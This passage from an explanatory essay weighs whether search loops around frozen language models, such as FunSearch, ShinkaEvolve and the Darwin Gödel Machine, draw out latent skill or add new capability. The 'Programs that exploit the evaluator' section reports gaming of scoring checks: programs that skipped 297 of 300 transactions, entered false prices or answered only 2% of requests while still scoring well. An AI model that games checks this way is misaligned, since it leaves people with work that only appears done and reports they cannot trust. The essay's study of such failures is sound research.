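where the offspring are the programs already made from it, σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and λ controls how much the score matters. A program with the median score has a weight of 0.5 if it has no offspring and 0.1 if it has four. The search therefore favours good programs without returning to the same one every time. It also rejects new programs that are nearly identical to old ones.

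With only 150 programs, ShinkaEvolve slightly beat AlphaEvolve's result on the problem of fitting 26 circles of any size into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Lange and colleagues then compared ways of choosing which program to edit. Always editing the initial program, which amounts to independent sampling, did worst. Always editing the best program so far did well at first and then stalled, and the weighted choice did best. This is evidence that accumulated feedback helps, but they matched the number of programs rather than the cost, and published the comparison for only this one problem.

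### Nine problems at $20 each

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with independent sampling and a simple sequential method on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Each method had $20 per problem to spend on Gemini 2.5 models. The sequential method generates a batch of programs, randomly selects some of those that ran successfully, regardless of score, to put in the next prompt, and repeats this for a few rounds.

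Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the sequential method did so on six. These are four of the results, with AlphaEvolve's for reference. Higher is better in every row:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
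| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve got a far better result on this problem, but the comparison isn't fair because it probably had a much larger budget and more guidance from experts.

The result for independent sampling matters most to the dispute, because the sequential method also feeds earlier programs back to the model. Against ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling won on two problems, tied on two and lost on five. Four of the losses were by less than 3%, and the largest, on the Heilbronn problem, was about 6%. Against the sequential method, independent sampling won on two, tied on three and lost on four. So earlier programs seem to help a little even when the scaffold doesn't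 select the best ones, and in that case the model deserves more of the credit for improving them. But Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may have decided some of these results.

The benefit of feedback was clearer in machine learning competitions, where each method had 24 hours to build a system that makes accurate predictions. The sequential method matched or beat AIDE, an evolutionary system designed for such competitions, in six of ten competitions, while independent sampling did so in only two.

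### Changing the problem instead of the search

The largest improvement in these experiments came from rewriting one of the nine problems, not from the model or the loop. The problem is to find the lowest possible bound in an uncertainty inequality from mathematical analysis. The known bound was 0.3523, and every method lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions and optimise them more easily. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482, a further improvement roughly 20 times as large as the first.

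People made a similar contribution to FunSearch when they noticed a symmetry and rewrote the skeleton to build only symmetric sets. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months on this kind of work, figuring out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. If a search breaks a record after months of such work, that is only weak evidence that the ability to break it was latent in the model, even if independent sampling would have broken the record too.

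Advice in the prompt can also have a large effect. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing recommends a type of numerical optimiser and suggests putting circles at the corners and edges. In Gideoni and colleagues' experiments, ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three with a prompt that gave little more than the problem. If researchers give this advice to one method and not to another, they may mistake the effect of the advice for an effect of the search.

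*Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (Pirazzini and Lange, 2026) found an even stronger effect with newer models, in a search for faster programs for least squares, a standard way of fitting equations to data. With a basic prompt and starting program, 200 independent samples brought no improvement. With a detailed prompt and a better starting program, independent sampling beat all the standard methods tested. On one task, an evolutionary search of 200 programs found a program 1.15 times as fast as the best of 200 independent samples. But splitting the 200 programs between two shorter evolutionary searches gave a slower program than independent sampling did, so the single search's advantage may be partly luck.

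### Counting tokens instead of programs

The largest comparison so far is by Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They ran three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They ran each system 40 times on each task, with 200 rounds per run, for a total of 600 runs. They also drew 8,000 independent samples per task, using only the task description as the prompt.

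An evolutionary system used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens for each new program, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. On average, one evolved program cost as much as about six independent samples. Most of the difference comes from the prompts, which contain the program to be edited and some earlier ones, and grow as the search continues. Some systems also make extra calls to plan the next steps.

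The team divided the best score from evolutionary search by the best score from independent sampling, first with equal numbers of programs and then with equal numbers of tokens. Each range covers the three systems:

| Task | Equal programs | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast (sending data between cloud servers cheaply) | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
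| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM (managing a language-model service) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolutionary search led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 comparisons, and independent sampling led slightly in one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolutionary search led by 23% to 28%. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

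Matching the two methods by tokens instead of by number of programs reduced evolutionary search's average advantage from about 9% to 7%, a smaller change than the paper's title might suggest. In 11 of the 15 comparisons, the methods were already within 5% of each other at equal numbers of programs. Giving independent sampling six times as many attempts made little difference because it had nearly stopped improving. On the Heilbronn problem, the last doubling of samples raised its best score by 1.4%. At that rate, catching up with evolutionary search would take at least 15 more doublings, or over 30,000 times as many samples.

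This is also why Oved and colleagues call their margins lower bounds. They could compare the methods only up to the number of tokens the 8,000 samples used, about a fifth of the evolutionary runs' total. Evolutionary search was still improving at that point, so a larger budget would probably have widened its lead. Companies also usually charge less for tokens a model reads than for those it writes, and much of evolutionary search's token use is reading. Its cost per program in dollars would therefore probably be less than six times that of independent sampling.

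A margin below 5% can also matter a great deal. FunSearch's record cap set was only 3.2% larger than the previous one. In Gideoni and colleagues' circle-packing test, independent sampling was only 0.15% behind ShinkaEvolve, enough to leave it short of AlphaEvolve's result. These differences are negligible for someone who wants a good program, but they may determine the answer for someone asking whether a model could have made a discovery without the loop.

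Repeating the experiment on the two mathematical tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results. Evolutionary search led by 1% to 7% on circle packing and by 17% to 26% on the Heilbronn problem. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the other three tasks, however, its average lead was 30%, and on Cloudcast it was 53% to 59%. How much evolutionary search helps therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

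### Programs that exploit the evaluator

Before Oved and colleagues checked the winning programs, evolutionary search appeared to have its largest advantage on transaction scheduling, where AdaEvolve scored five times as high as independent sampling. The task is to order database transactions so that they all finish quickly. The winning program scheduled only one transaction from each of three sets of 100 and ignored the other 297. The evaluator had checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that every transaction appeared.

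The team ran the programs again and gave credit only to those that scheduled every transaction. AdaEvolve's advantage fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02. Only three of the 120 evolutionary runs on this task had produced a winning program that left transactions out, but a search that keeps the highest score needs to find such a program only once. The model is then prompted to edit that program, so the trick spreads to later ones. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it.

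Two other evaluators had similar faults. On Cloudcast, a program could enter false prices for sending data, and on PRISM, a program could get a good score while answering only 2% of requests. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found a fault in a signal-processing evaluator that other teams had used. After they corrected the fault, their own system's score fell from 0.93 to 0.79, but it still ranked first.

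A search can also go wrong if the evaluator's scores are noisy. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design scaffolds for competition mathematics questions, and with each method they picked the scaffold that did best on a small set of questions. On new questions, the accuracy of the chosen scaffolds fell by more than 10 percentage points, and all of them did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The new questions were probably harder, but the accuracy of that simple method fell by only about 5 points, which suggests that the searches had mostly selected scaffolds that scored well by luck.

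These faults affect the evidence for both views. An inflated score can make a loop appear to have created an ability when it has only found a way to avoid the task. This objection doesn't apply to FunSearch's main results because cap sets are easy to check.

### How much of the loop is needed

Some of the evidence against elaborate evolutionary systems does not support independent sampling. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) removed almost everything from the evolutionary loop except the best program so far. Their method asks a frozen model for 64 or 512 separate edits of that program, keeps the best result, and repeats the process from there. With a 20-billion-parameter model, it beat every published result for circle packing after 14 rounds of 512 edits. It clearly beat independent sampling on that problem and was also ahead on a problem posed by the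 mathematician Paul Erdős, but the two methods did not differ significantly on a problem about sums and differences of sets.

Beck and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of answers rather than equal numbers of tokens, and ran each method only three times. Their result also seems to conflict with Lange and colleagues' finding that always editing the best program soon stalls. The results may differ because hill sampling tries many edits of a program before moving on, so it is less likely to miss a rare improvement.

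Changing the weights during the search raised the average score but lowered the best one, and independent sampling from the unchanged model did better. In these experiments, storing one good program outside the model was more useful than training the model on its results.

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, reached a similar conclusion about complexity. They tested 30 search designs on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than three million answers. No design was reliably best, and versions of OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler loops. Their baseline was a loop that always edits the best program, so they didn't test whether a loop is better than independent sampling.

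How people divide the budget also affects which method appears to win. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared one long run with many shorter ones. On Cloudcast, EvoX came last of the three systems when each had one run and first when each had 40. On PRISM with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 rounds, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. Using many short runs is a compromise between evolutionary search and independent sampling, because each run accumulates feedback but the runs don't influence one another.

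Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, offers the strongest evidence for independent sampling. Smith built an agent that writes programs to find recurring patterns in DNA, and made it follow the scientific method by stating hypotheses, making predictions and reviewing each result. He tested ten versions of this process, most with some of these steps removed, and compared 15 rounds of each with the best of 15 independent samples. Seven of the ten did no better than the samples. The full version did worse than the samples and used seven to eight times as many tokens.

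Smith concludes that such agents don't "reason their way past what training placed in the weights", which is close to the elicitation view. But the most successful version was still a loop, which showed the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt. Smith's results are good evidence that the scientific steps didn't help, but 15 rounds on one task with one model can't establish a limit on loops in general.

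AgentDiscover instead gives the model more control. Farahbakhsh and colleagues let a coding agent run its own search, with a database of every earlier attempt. The agent decides which attempts to look up, runs experiments and writes its own tools, while a separate server scores its programs. The team compared it with other systems, all using Claude Opus 5, on the task of making a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. AgentDiscover reached 1,016 cycles for $25, while the best of the others reached 1,098 with budgets of up to $118.

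This comparison includes no independent sampling, so it doesn't measure what a loop adds. But decisions that FunSearch's designers wrote into the scaffold now come from the model, so the model should get the credit for them. The scaffold then elicits the ability to plan a search from the model. The stored attempts and the evaluator's scores still come from outside the model, though more stored text isn't always better. When the search had stalled, starting a new session with an empty context made an improvement more likely, even though the new agent could still consult the database.

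### Which tasks reward accumulated feedback

The Heilbronn problem is the clearest case of a task that benefits from feedback. Oved and colleagues think it allows a long series of improvements, so editing a good program keeps helping, while on their other tasks a fresh sample is almost as good. Gideoni and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since independent sampling did worst on the same problem. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) gives another example, designing programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. With 64 programs per run, evolutionary search kept improving while independent sampling gained little after the first few draws.

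Feedback helps less when a single attempt can come close to the best result. In circle packing, a model that can use a standard numerical optimiser to place the circles can write a good program on its first attempt. Methods may also tie because a task leaves no room for improvement. On PRISM, all five systems in Farahbakhsh and colleagues' comparison got the same score.

By these standards, FunSearch's problems seem to be ones where feedback helps, since the version with only the initial prompt did much worse than the full system. Counting tokens would probably change that comparison by less than a factor of six, because FunSearch's prompts were short and each one yielded four programs. But nobody has published the comparison at equal cost.

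The newer studies can't fill this gap. Their models are much stronger than Codey, and it isn't obvious whether that favors evolutionary search or independent sampling. A weaker model's fresh samples are worse, which makes a good starting program more valuable, but its edits are worse too. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) reports that a model's general ability is distinct from its usefulness in a search, so one can't simply extrapolate from strong models to weak ones. The budgets also differ, since Oved and colleagues stopped at 8,000 programs per system and task, while FunSearch's best run on the large admissible set needed 1.7 million calls to the model.

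There seems to be no published test of whether a current model can write FunSearch's constructions directly, and a success would be hard to interpret because the model may have seen FunSearch's published programs in training. Gideoni and colleagues could rule out this problem for AlphaEvolve's results because Gemini 2.5's training data ended in January 2025, several months before AlphaEvolve appeared. For FunSearch, a fair test would need a model whose training data predates FunSearch's publication, or a closely related problem whose best solution nobody has published. Even if a newer model succeeded without a loop, Codey might still have needed one.

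## What each view says about FunSearch, and where the views part

FunSearch can reach programs that its model would almost never write in a single attempt. Suppose a solution needs 20 improvements, and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proposing each one. The chance that a single program contains all 20 is 1 in 10^60. But if an evaluator keeps each improvement and the scaffold puts the improved program into the next prompt, each improvement takes 1,000 proposals on average. The whole search then takes 20,000 proposals on average, and only about one search in 50 would need more than 30,000.

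The totals differ so much because the loop adds up the waiting times, whereas a single attempt multiplies the probabilities. If the improvements have probabilities p₁ to p₂₀,

average proposals with the loop = 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p₂₀,

average attempts without it = 1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p₂₀.

If the improvements have to come in order, about 20 of 20,000 independent samples would contain the first one, and there is only a 2% chance that at least one sample would contain both the first and the second.

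### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that every improvement raises the score. If the evaluator rewards only a complete solution, a program with 19 improvements scores the same as a program with none. The scaffold then has no reason to keep it, and the advantage of the loop disappears. There are also cases in between, where the score rises only after several improvements arrive together:

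| Improvements needed before the score rises | Average number of proposals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 10 million |
| 4 | 5 trillion |
| 20 | 10^60 |

These figures apply to a scaffold that throws away any program that doesn't raise the score. FunSearch stores every working program, so a change that only helps later can survive. But the program containing that change is stored with others that have the same score, and nothing marks it as promising.

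The calculation also assumes that the model can find the improvements one after another, each with the same probability. In practice, later improvements tend to be harder to find. In FunSearch's best run on the admissible set I(15,10), the last 75 vectors took about 1.64 million calls to the model. The symmetric skeleton adds vectors in multiples of three, so those 75 vectors represent at most 25 improvements, an average of more than 65,000 calls each. The hardest steps therefore account for most of the calls. If one of the 20 improvements had a probability of one in a million, the average total would rise from 20,000 proposals to about 1,019,000. If one had a probability of zero, the search would never finish.

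Finally, the evaluator has to be sound. If it wrongly accepted one in 1,000 of the proposals that aren't improvements, and each mistake undid an earlier gain, the search would go backwards about as often as forwards. Faults that a program can exploit are worse, because the loop builds on them, as it did in the transaction-scheduling runs that Oved and colleagues examined. The cap set problem fits these two assumptions well, because FunSearch's evaluator for it is sound and scores can rise one vector at a time.

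### The verdicts

The table applies each view to the cap set of size 512 and to the skill of proposing useful edits. "Latent" means the frozen model, Codey, already had the capability.

| View | Size-512 cap set | Proposing useful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Any probability above zero | Latent under plain sampling. Undecided for FunSearch's decoder with the first prompt, because the decoder discards unlikely tokens | Latent, but UNIFORM has this skill too |
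| Success within k samples | Undecided, because nobody has published a test of independent sampling on this task | Latent for a large enough k, since the search found many improvements |
| Some prompt draws it out | Latent if a prompt may quote the answer. Otherwise undecided, because the late prompts contain programs that the search found | Latent if one good edit in a batch is enough. Undecided for single edits |
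| Little has to be added | Undecided, because nobody knows how much information the model needed | Latent, since the prompt gives two programs and no advice on improving them |
| Reliable success when directed at the task | Not shown, since even the full system succeeded in only 4 of 140 runs | Undecided, because nobody has tested what the edits are directed at |
| The whole system has it | Not latent, because the system produced the set and the model alone did not | Latent if the model gets credit for its own step. On a strict version, the system has this skill too |

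FunSearch's top-p filter complicates the first verdict. The model wrote the winning program, so the program must have passed the filter with the prompt that led to it. But the first prompt contains only a function that returns 0, and nobody has checked whether a program that builds 512 vectors could pass the filter with that prompt.

For the second view, the nearest evidence is the version of FunSearch that used only the initial prompt, but the team tested it on I(15,10), not on cap sets. The full system used on the order of a million samples per run and found the cap set in one run in 35, or roughly 35 million samples per success. Someone who allows only a few hundred attempts would have to say that FunSearch couldn't find the cap set either.

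The third verdict depends on how close the search already was to the winning program when the model wrote it. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* prints that program but not the two programs in the prompt that produced it. If one of them already built a set of 500 vectors, the final edit may have been small, and the prompt contained most of the solution. The prompt didn't contain the winning program, so this isn't the kind of copying that Harding and Sharadin exclude. But the result would still be weak evidence that the model could have found the program from a prompt written before the search.

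Their behavioural test would also help with the fifth row. A researcher could keep the two programs in a late prompt but change the stated goal, for example to finding the smallest cap set to which no vector can be added. If the model's edits still produced the same range of set sizes, they were probably not directed at finding large cap sets. The model might only have been continuing a series of Python functions, in which case the direction towards larger sets came from the evaluator.

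### Counting the information

The winning program has 32 lines below its heading and about 450 characters, ignoring indentation, or about 3,600 bits at 8 bits per character. A model trained on Python code would need fewer bits to write the program, especially since several lines repeat.

These are rough maximums for what came from outside the model:

| Source | What it supplied | Bits |
|---|---|---|
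| Evaluator | Which programs to keep | about 3,000 |
| Skeleton | The rule that turns priorities into a cap set | about 2,200 |
| People | Two comments that describe the task | about 750 |
| People | The choice of the best of 140 runs | about 7 |

The evaluator's figure comes from treating the run as a simple series of rounds. The starting function builds a set of 256 vectors, so a search that scores only dimension 8 can enlarge that set at most 256 times before reaching 512 vectors. Dividing a million programs evenly among 256 improvements makes each one the best of about 3,900, which amounts to about 12 bits per improvement. This estimate leaves out the islands and any program that proved useful without raising the size. By the same method, the evaluator in the 20-step example supplies about 200 bits, enough to make up for odds of 1 in 10^60.

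The skeleton's figure is the length of its nine-line building function at 8 bits per character, excluding the helper functions it calls. This probably overstates the skeleton's contribution, since the function uses a textbook method that a model trained on code may well know. The figure also understates the contribution by leaving out the choice to search for a priority function, which may have been the difficult part.

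People contributed much more to the later record, because they built the symmetry they had noticed into the search for I(15,10). A full set has one vector for each of the 3,003 ways to choose ten nonzero positions out of 15, and each nonzero entry can be 1 or 2, so specifying one candidate takes 30,030 bits. With the symmetry built in, only 101 choices remain, 51 among 32 options and 50 among 16, and specifying them takes 455 bits. The symmetry therefore removed more than 98% of the bits, although it still left about 10^137 candidates, far too many to try one by one.

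None of these totals measures how much the model contributed to the cap set. Measuring that would require knowing how improbable a solution was under the first prompt. Researchers could estimate this with StarCoder, an open model that predates FunSearch's publication. They would give it the first prompt, record the probability p of each token in the winning program, and add up log₂(1/p). A total of 300 bits would mean that the evaluator could have supplied all the missing information several times over. But this would measure only how improbable one particular text is, and other programs may build equally large sets.

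Even an exact count of the bits wouldn't show which ones were hard to find, as with the mathematician who needed a 10-bit hint. It also wouldn't show whether to treat the programs in the late prompts as outside information, since the model wrote them and the evaluator only chose among them.

### Whether the capability belongs to the model or the system

The best argument for crediting the model is that the rest of FunSearch can't replace what its weights contain. With the same skeleton and evaluator, random edits levelled off well short of the full I(15,10) set. The weights also stay the same when moved to another scaffold, so it makes sense to ask which capabilities move with them.

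The other side can point out that the loop was at least as hard to replace as the model, since the search performed worse when the team stopped feeding programs back into the prompt than when it replaced Codey with StarCoder.

Harding and Sharadin consider a perfect content filter that blocks every harmful answer a model produces. They conclude that the system of model and filter lacks the harmful ability, while the model keeps it. If adding a part can remove an ability from the system without changing what the model can do, then adding a different part can presumably give the system an ability that the model still lacks. A defender of the elicitation view would reply that some scaffolds work by removing an obstacle, as switching off a filter does. This describes a scaffold that fixes the format of an answer well, but it poorly describes an evaluator that supplies scores the model never had.

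Researchers could measure how much the model and the loop each contribute by running several models in several loops on the cap set problem, with random edits as one of the "models" and random selection as one of the loops. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* varied only the model. It tested 15 models in the same loop on eight tasks, including two versions of bin packing. The results differed widely, so the model matters, but the experiment can't show how much the loop matters. Testing every model in every loop would settle what each part contributes, though people could still disagree about the wording, that is, which part "has" the capability.

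### Whether the capability is the result or the step

The elicitation view is strong if the capability is making a single small improvement. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* says the model's suggestions "marginally improve over existing ones", and the model was clearly able to make such suggestions. Every edit on the way to the record came from the same frozen weights. On this view, the ability produces the record when someone uses it often enough and saves the results.

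The reply is that people were impressed by the record rather than the individual edits. In the 20-step example, crediting the model with the whole solution because it produced each step ignores the 200 bits of selection in between.

There is some evidence that making good edits and writing good solutions are separate skills. In the experiments with 15 models, each search had 30 rounds of 10 proposals. The researchers measured how often a round beat the best score so far, and how well each model did in a dozen attempts without the loop. The first measure explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as the second. DeepSeek-V3 did best in the first round but did not make the largest gains afterward. On a route-planning task with 60 cities, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Mistral model started about equally well, but only Gemini kept improving.

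A search that improves more often will usually finish higher, so the two measures are bound to be related, and the comparison is less impressive than it sounds. The finding that models with more unusual solutions did no better in the end is more informative. FunSearch's developers described their model as a source of diverse programs, but these results suggest that small, dependable refinements matter more. If that also holds for cap sets, the model's step takes skill and does more than supply variations.

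To test this directly, researchers could measure the chance that an edit improves a program at each set size, from 256 vectors up to 511, and use the formula for the loop to predict how long the search should take. If the prediction matched the real runs, the steps and the selection would explain the record without crediting the model with any further ability. If real searches were much faster than predicted, the model might be doing something more, such as combining ideas from the two programs in its prompt.

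### Which budget applies

People who favour independent sampling can argue that both methods deserve the same budget. If FunSearch may generate a million programs and discard nearly all of them, the frozen model should get as many attempts before anyone concludes that it lacks the capability. The budget should also count FunSearch's failed runs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* estimates in its supplement that two million samples for I(15,10) would cost $800 to $1,400 with StarCoder at the prices of the time. If a cap set run cost about the same, one success in 35 runs would put the budget for independent sampling at $28,000 to $49,000.

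The opposing argument is that succeeding with a budget this large isn't what people mean by having a capability. Someone who says a model can write a sorting program means that it will do so when asked, perhaps after a few tries. By that standard the record wasn't latent, however well independent sampling might do with $49,000.

How the methods compare also depends on whether we limit money or time. Gideoni and colleagues gave every method the same amount of money, but the two simple methods took one to three hours per mathematical problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. Independent sampling can run all its samples at once, so it looks better under a deadline than under a spending limit.

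How much this matters depends on the number of steps. Suppose each proposal in the loop uses six times as many tokens as an independent sample, and each improvement again has a probability of 1 in 1,000. If a solution needs one improvement, the loop uses six times as many tokens as independent sampling. If it needs two, independent sampling uses about 80 times as many as the loop, and if it needs 20, no realistic choice of budget would let independent sampling match the loop. The dispute about budgets therefore matters only for problems that a model can solve in one or two steps.

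Nobody knows how many steps the 512 vectors required. Researchers could test whether the budget matters by drawing independent samples from the first prompt until they had used as many tokens as 35 full runs, then plotting the best size found against tokens used. If the curve flattened at, say, 400 vectors, a larger budget would be unlikely to help. If it was still rising near 500, whether the capability counts as latent would depend on how much sampling one allows.

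### Whether filtered output comes from outside

The late prompts contain better programs than the model would write from the first prompt, yet the model wrote all of them. One side can say that nothing came from outside the model. The evaluator discarded most of the programs but never added any code, and choosing which programs to keep doesn't make it their author.

UNIFORM is a good reason to doubt this. If an evaluator filtered UNIFORM's random tokens for long enough, keeping each useful fragment, it could eventually assemble the record-breaking program. UNIFORM would have produced every token, but nobody would say that the program was latent in it. The information about which tokens to keep came from running the code and measuring the cap sets. The same is true of FunSearch, to a lesser degree. The number of vectors a priority function produces is a fact about cap sets that the model didn't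 have to know.

Counting all filtered output as the model's own would also credit the model with some of what people did. The researchers noticed the symmetry in a program the model had written. The model didn't recognise the symmetry or guess that it would hold for larger sets. Yet on this view, one could argue that the 455-bit search for I(15,10) also came from inside the model, because the model wrote the program.

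An experiment could test part of this disagreement. Researchers could replace the search's evaluator with the frozen model itself, which would predict which of two programs builds the larger cap set without running either. They would use the real evaluator only to measure the final result. If this search did nearly as well as FunSearch, the model already had the information needed for selection, and it would be fair to say that the filtering added little from outside. If the search failed to produce better programs, the information came from running them.

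A simpler version of FunSearch would still feed earlier programs back into the prompt but choose them at random from those that work. The sequential method works in a similar way and did about as well as ShinkaEvolve, which suggests that on some tasks the scores hardly matter until the final program is chosen. The published FunSearch ablations don't separate the effect of showing the model earlier programs from the effect of selecting those programs by score. The version with only the initial prompt removed both, so its poor results could be due to losing either one.

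## Whether a latent capability implies a ceiling

Some people use the claim that scaffolding only elicits to make a forecast. If a scaffold can only bring out what is already in the weights, then improvement through scaffolding has to stop when there is nothing left to bring out. The argument has two premises:

1. Anything a frozen model does inside a scaffold is something the model already had.
2. What a model has can't change while its weights stay the same.

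Together, the two premises imply that no scaffold can take a frozen model past a fixed limit. The argument is valid if "has" means the same thing throughout, but it is hard to find a meaning that makes both premises true and the limit informative.

### Weak and strict criteria

If every output to which a model assigns more than zero probability counts as latent, both premises are true under plain sampling. But the ceiling is then the set of all possible texts, which doesn't help a forecaster predict how good next year's agents will be. Counting whatever some prompt can elicit as latent is almost as uninformative, since the prompt may contain a program or the answer itself.

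*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) describes a similar ceiling. An agent may rewrite its solver, its evaluator and even its method of improving itself, but it still can't solve a problem that no program with the same resources could solve. This limit doesn't account for time or memory, so it doesn't rule out finding the largest cap set in dimension 8, which a program could in principle do by checking every combination. Lu accepts that such results put no ceiling on practical improvement.

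Now suppose a model has only the capabilities it shows within 1,000 samples from a plain request. This limit would exclude a great deal, so a forecaster could use it. But the first premise would then need evidence, and a stepwise search may make it false. In the example with 20 improvements, the loop finds a program that independent sampling would almost never produce. FunSearch's search for a full I(15,10) set is probably a real case, since the version with only the initial prompt never found one.

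The forecast is tempting because its premises seem obvious under the weak criterion and its conclusion seems important under the strict one. The other views don't support it either. If latency depends on how little has to be added, the evaluator can keep adding information for as long as the search runs. If the capability belongs to the whole system, the first premise is false.

### The defence from a fixed skill

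The best defence of the forecast applies it to individual steps instead of finished results. The model proposes every edit, and its skill at this depends on weights that never change. So once the easy improvements are gone, the model will rarely find another. FunSearch's best run on I(15,10) fits this description, because the last few vectors took nearly all of its calls.

But gains can level off without reaching a ceiling. Suppose one edit in ten improves a program at first, and this chance halves after every improvement. Ten improvements take about 10,000 edits on average, and 20 take about 10 million. Progress will seem to have stopped, although another improvement is always possible and doubling the number of edits yields about one more. If the agent first stores a tool that makes every later edit ten times as likely to help, those extra edits yield about three more.

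Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that gains must shrink towards zero if every round of revision raises a score that has a maximum. With scores from 0 to 1,

total of all future gains ≤ 1 − starting score.

An agent that scores 50% on a test can't gain more than 50 points by any method, even one that changes its weights, so this limit doesn't come from the weights being frozen. A ceiling that depends on the weights is a further assumption, and on a given test that ceiling might be 100%.

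Their measurements don't settle the matter either. They had a coding agent revise its work on 55 software faults. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the average gain fell from 9.7 percentage points in the first round to 3.3 in the third, and with the stronger Claude Sonnet it fell from 15.6 to 2.9. Part of this fall would have happened anyway, since solved tasks can't improve and the unsolved ones are harder. They also found that the amount of code programmers change shrinks over a working session with AI tools, much as it did before those tools existed.

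*StudyBench* (2026) compares five self-improvement methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Two of them, ACE and GEPA, leave the weights unchanged, and both levelled off. In all three of its runs, ACE made nearly all its progress in the first 8.5 of about 62.5 hours of processor time. The three methods that retrained the model did no better. Two peaked and then declined, and one never improved. A plateau is therefore not a sign of frozen weights in particular. ACE levelled off at about 42% and GEPA at about 44%, so ACE probably had not reached the model's limit, though the gap is small.

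The main reply to the defence is that the weights determine how a model responds to each prompt, but the scaffold determines which prompts it gets. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) proves a limit for cases where two equally common software faults look identical in the model's prompt but need opposite fixes. However long the model reasons, it can't respond differently to the two faults, so it will be right at most half of the time on average. If the scaffold runs a test that tells the faults apart, the limit disappears. A scaffold that brings in no new information therefore has a ceiling, but one that runs code and stores the results can get past it. The model still has to use those results well, and only experiments can show whether it does.

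### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber imagined a program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. The system starts with one simple coding agent, a frozen model with a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files.

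In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs from its own tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks. It adds the new agent to the archive if the agent can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because later changes may build on it. The agents can't change the rules for selection and scoring.

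The score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes in both experiments. The agents learned to replace specific text instead of a whole file, to take earlier attempts into account, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

The team then put other models into the best agent from the SWE-bench run, without any further search:

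| Model | Score with the first agent | Score with the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The same agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score, although the search that produced it had used only SWE-bench.

Much of this looks like elicitation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newer model, scored slightly lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the first agent but much higher with the best one. Its 19% probably reflects the first agent's crude tools more than the model's ability. Making several attempts and choosing among them is also close to independent sampling, so if we count what a model can do in a few attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could already solve many of the extra tasks.

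But describing the gain as elicitation wouldn't have helped anyone predict it. The first agent's 20% score didn't indicate that the model could reach 50%, or that 50% was the most it could do. The ablations also suggest that skill at proposing improvements wasn't fixed. When the team had the first agent write every change, progress soon tapered off, so the improved agents were evidently better at writing further improvements, even though their weights were the same. Without the archive, the system made very little progress.

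The team describes the system as "inherently limited by the capabilities of the underlying FM [foundation model]". The table gives this some support, since the same scaffold added 40 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only 10 for o3-mini. But the experiments don't show where the limit is, and the team leaves open whether a longer run would have continued to improve. They also didn't compare the search, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, with spending the same money on more attempts by the first agent.

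### The successors

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes several later systems, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which selects agents to modify based on how well their descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. Two systems from 2026 provide better evidence about whether an agent's skill at making improvements is fixed when its weights are frozen.

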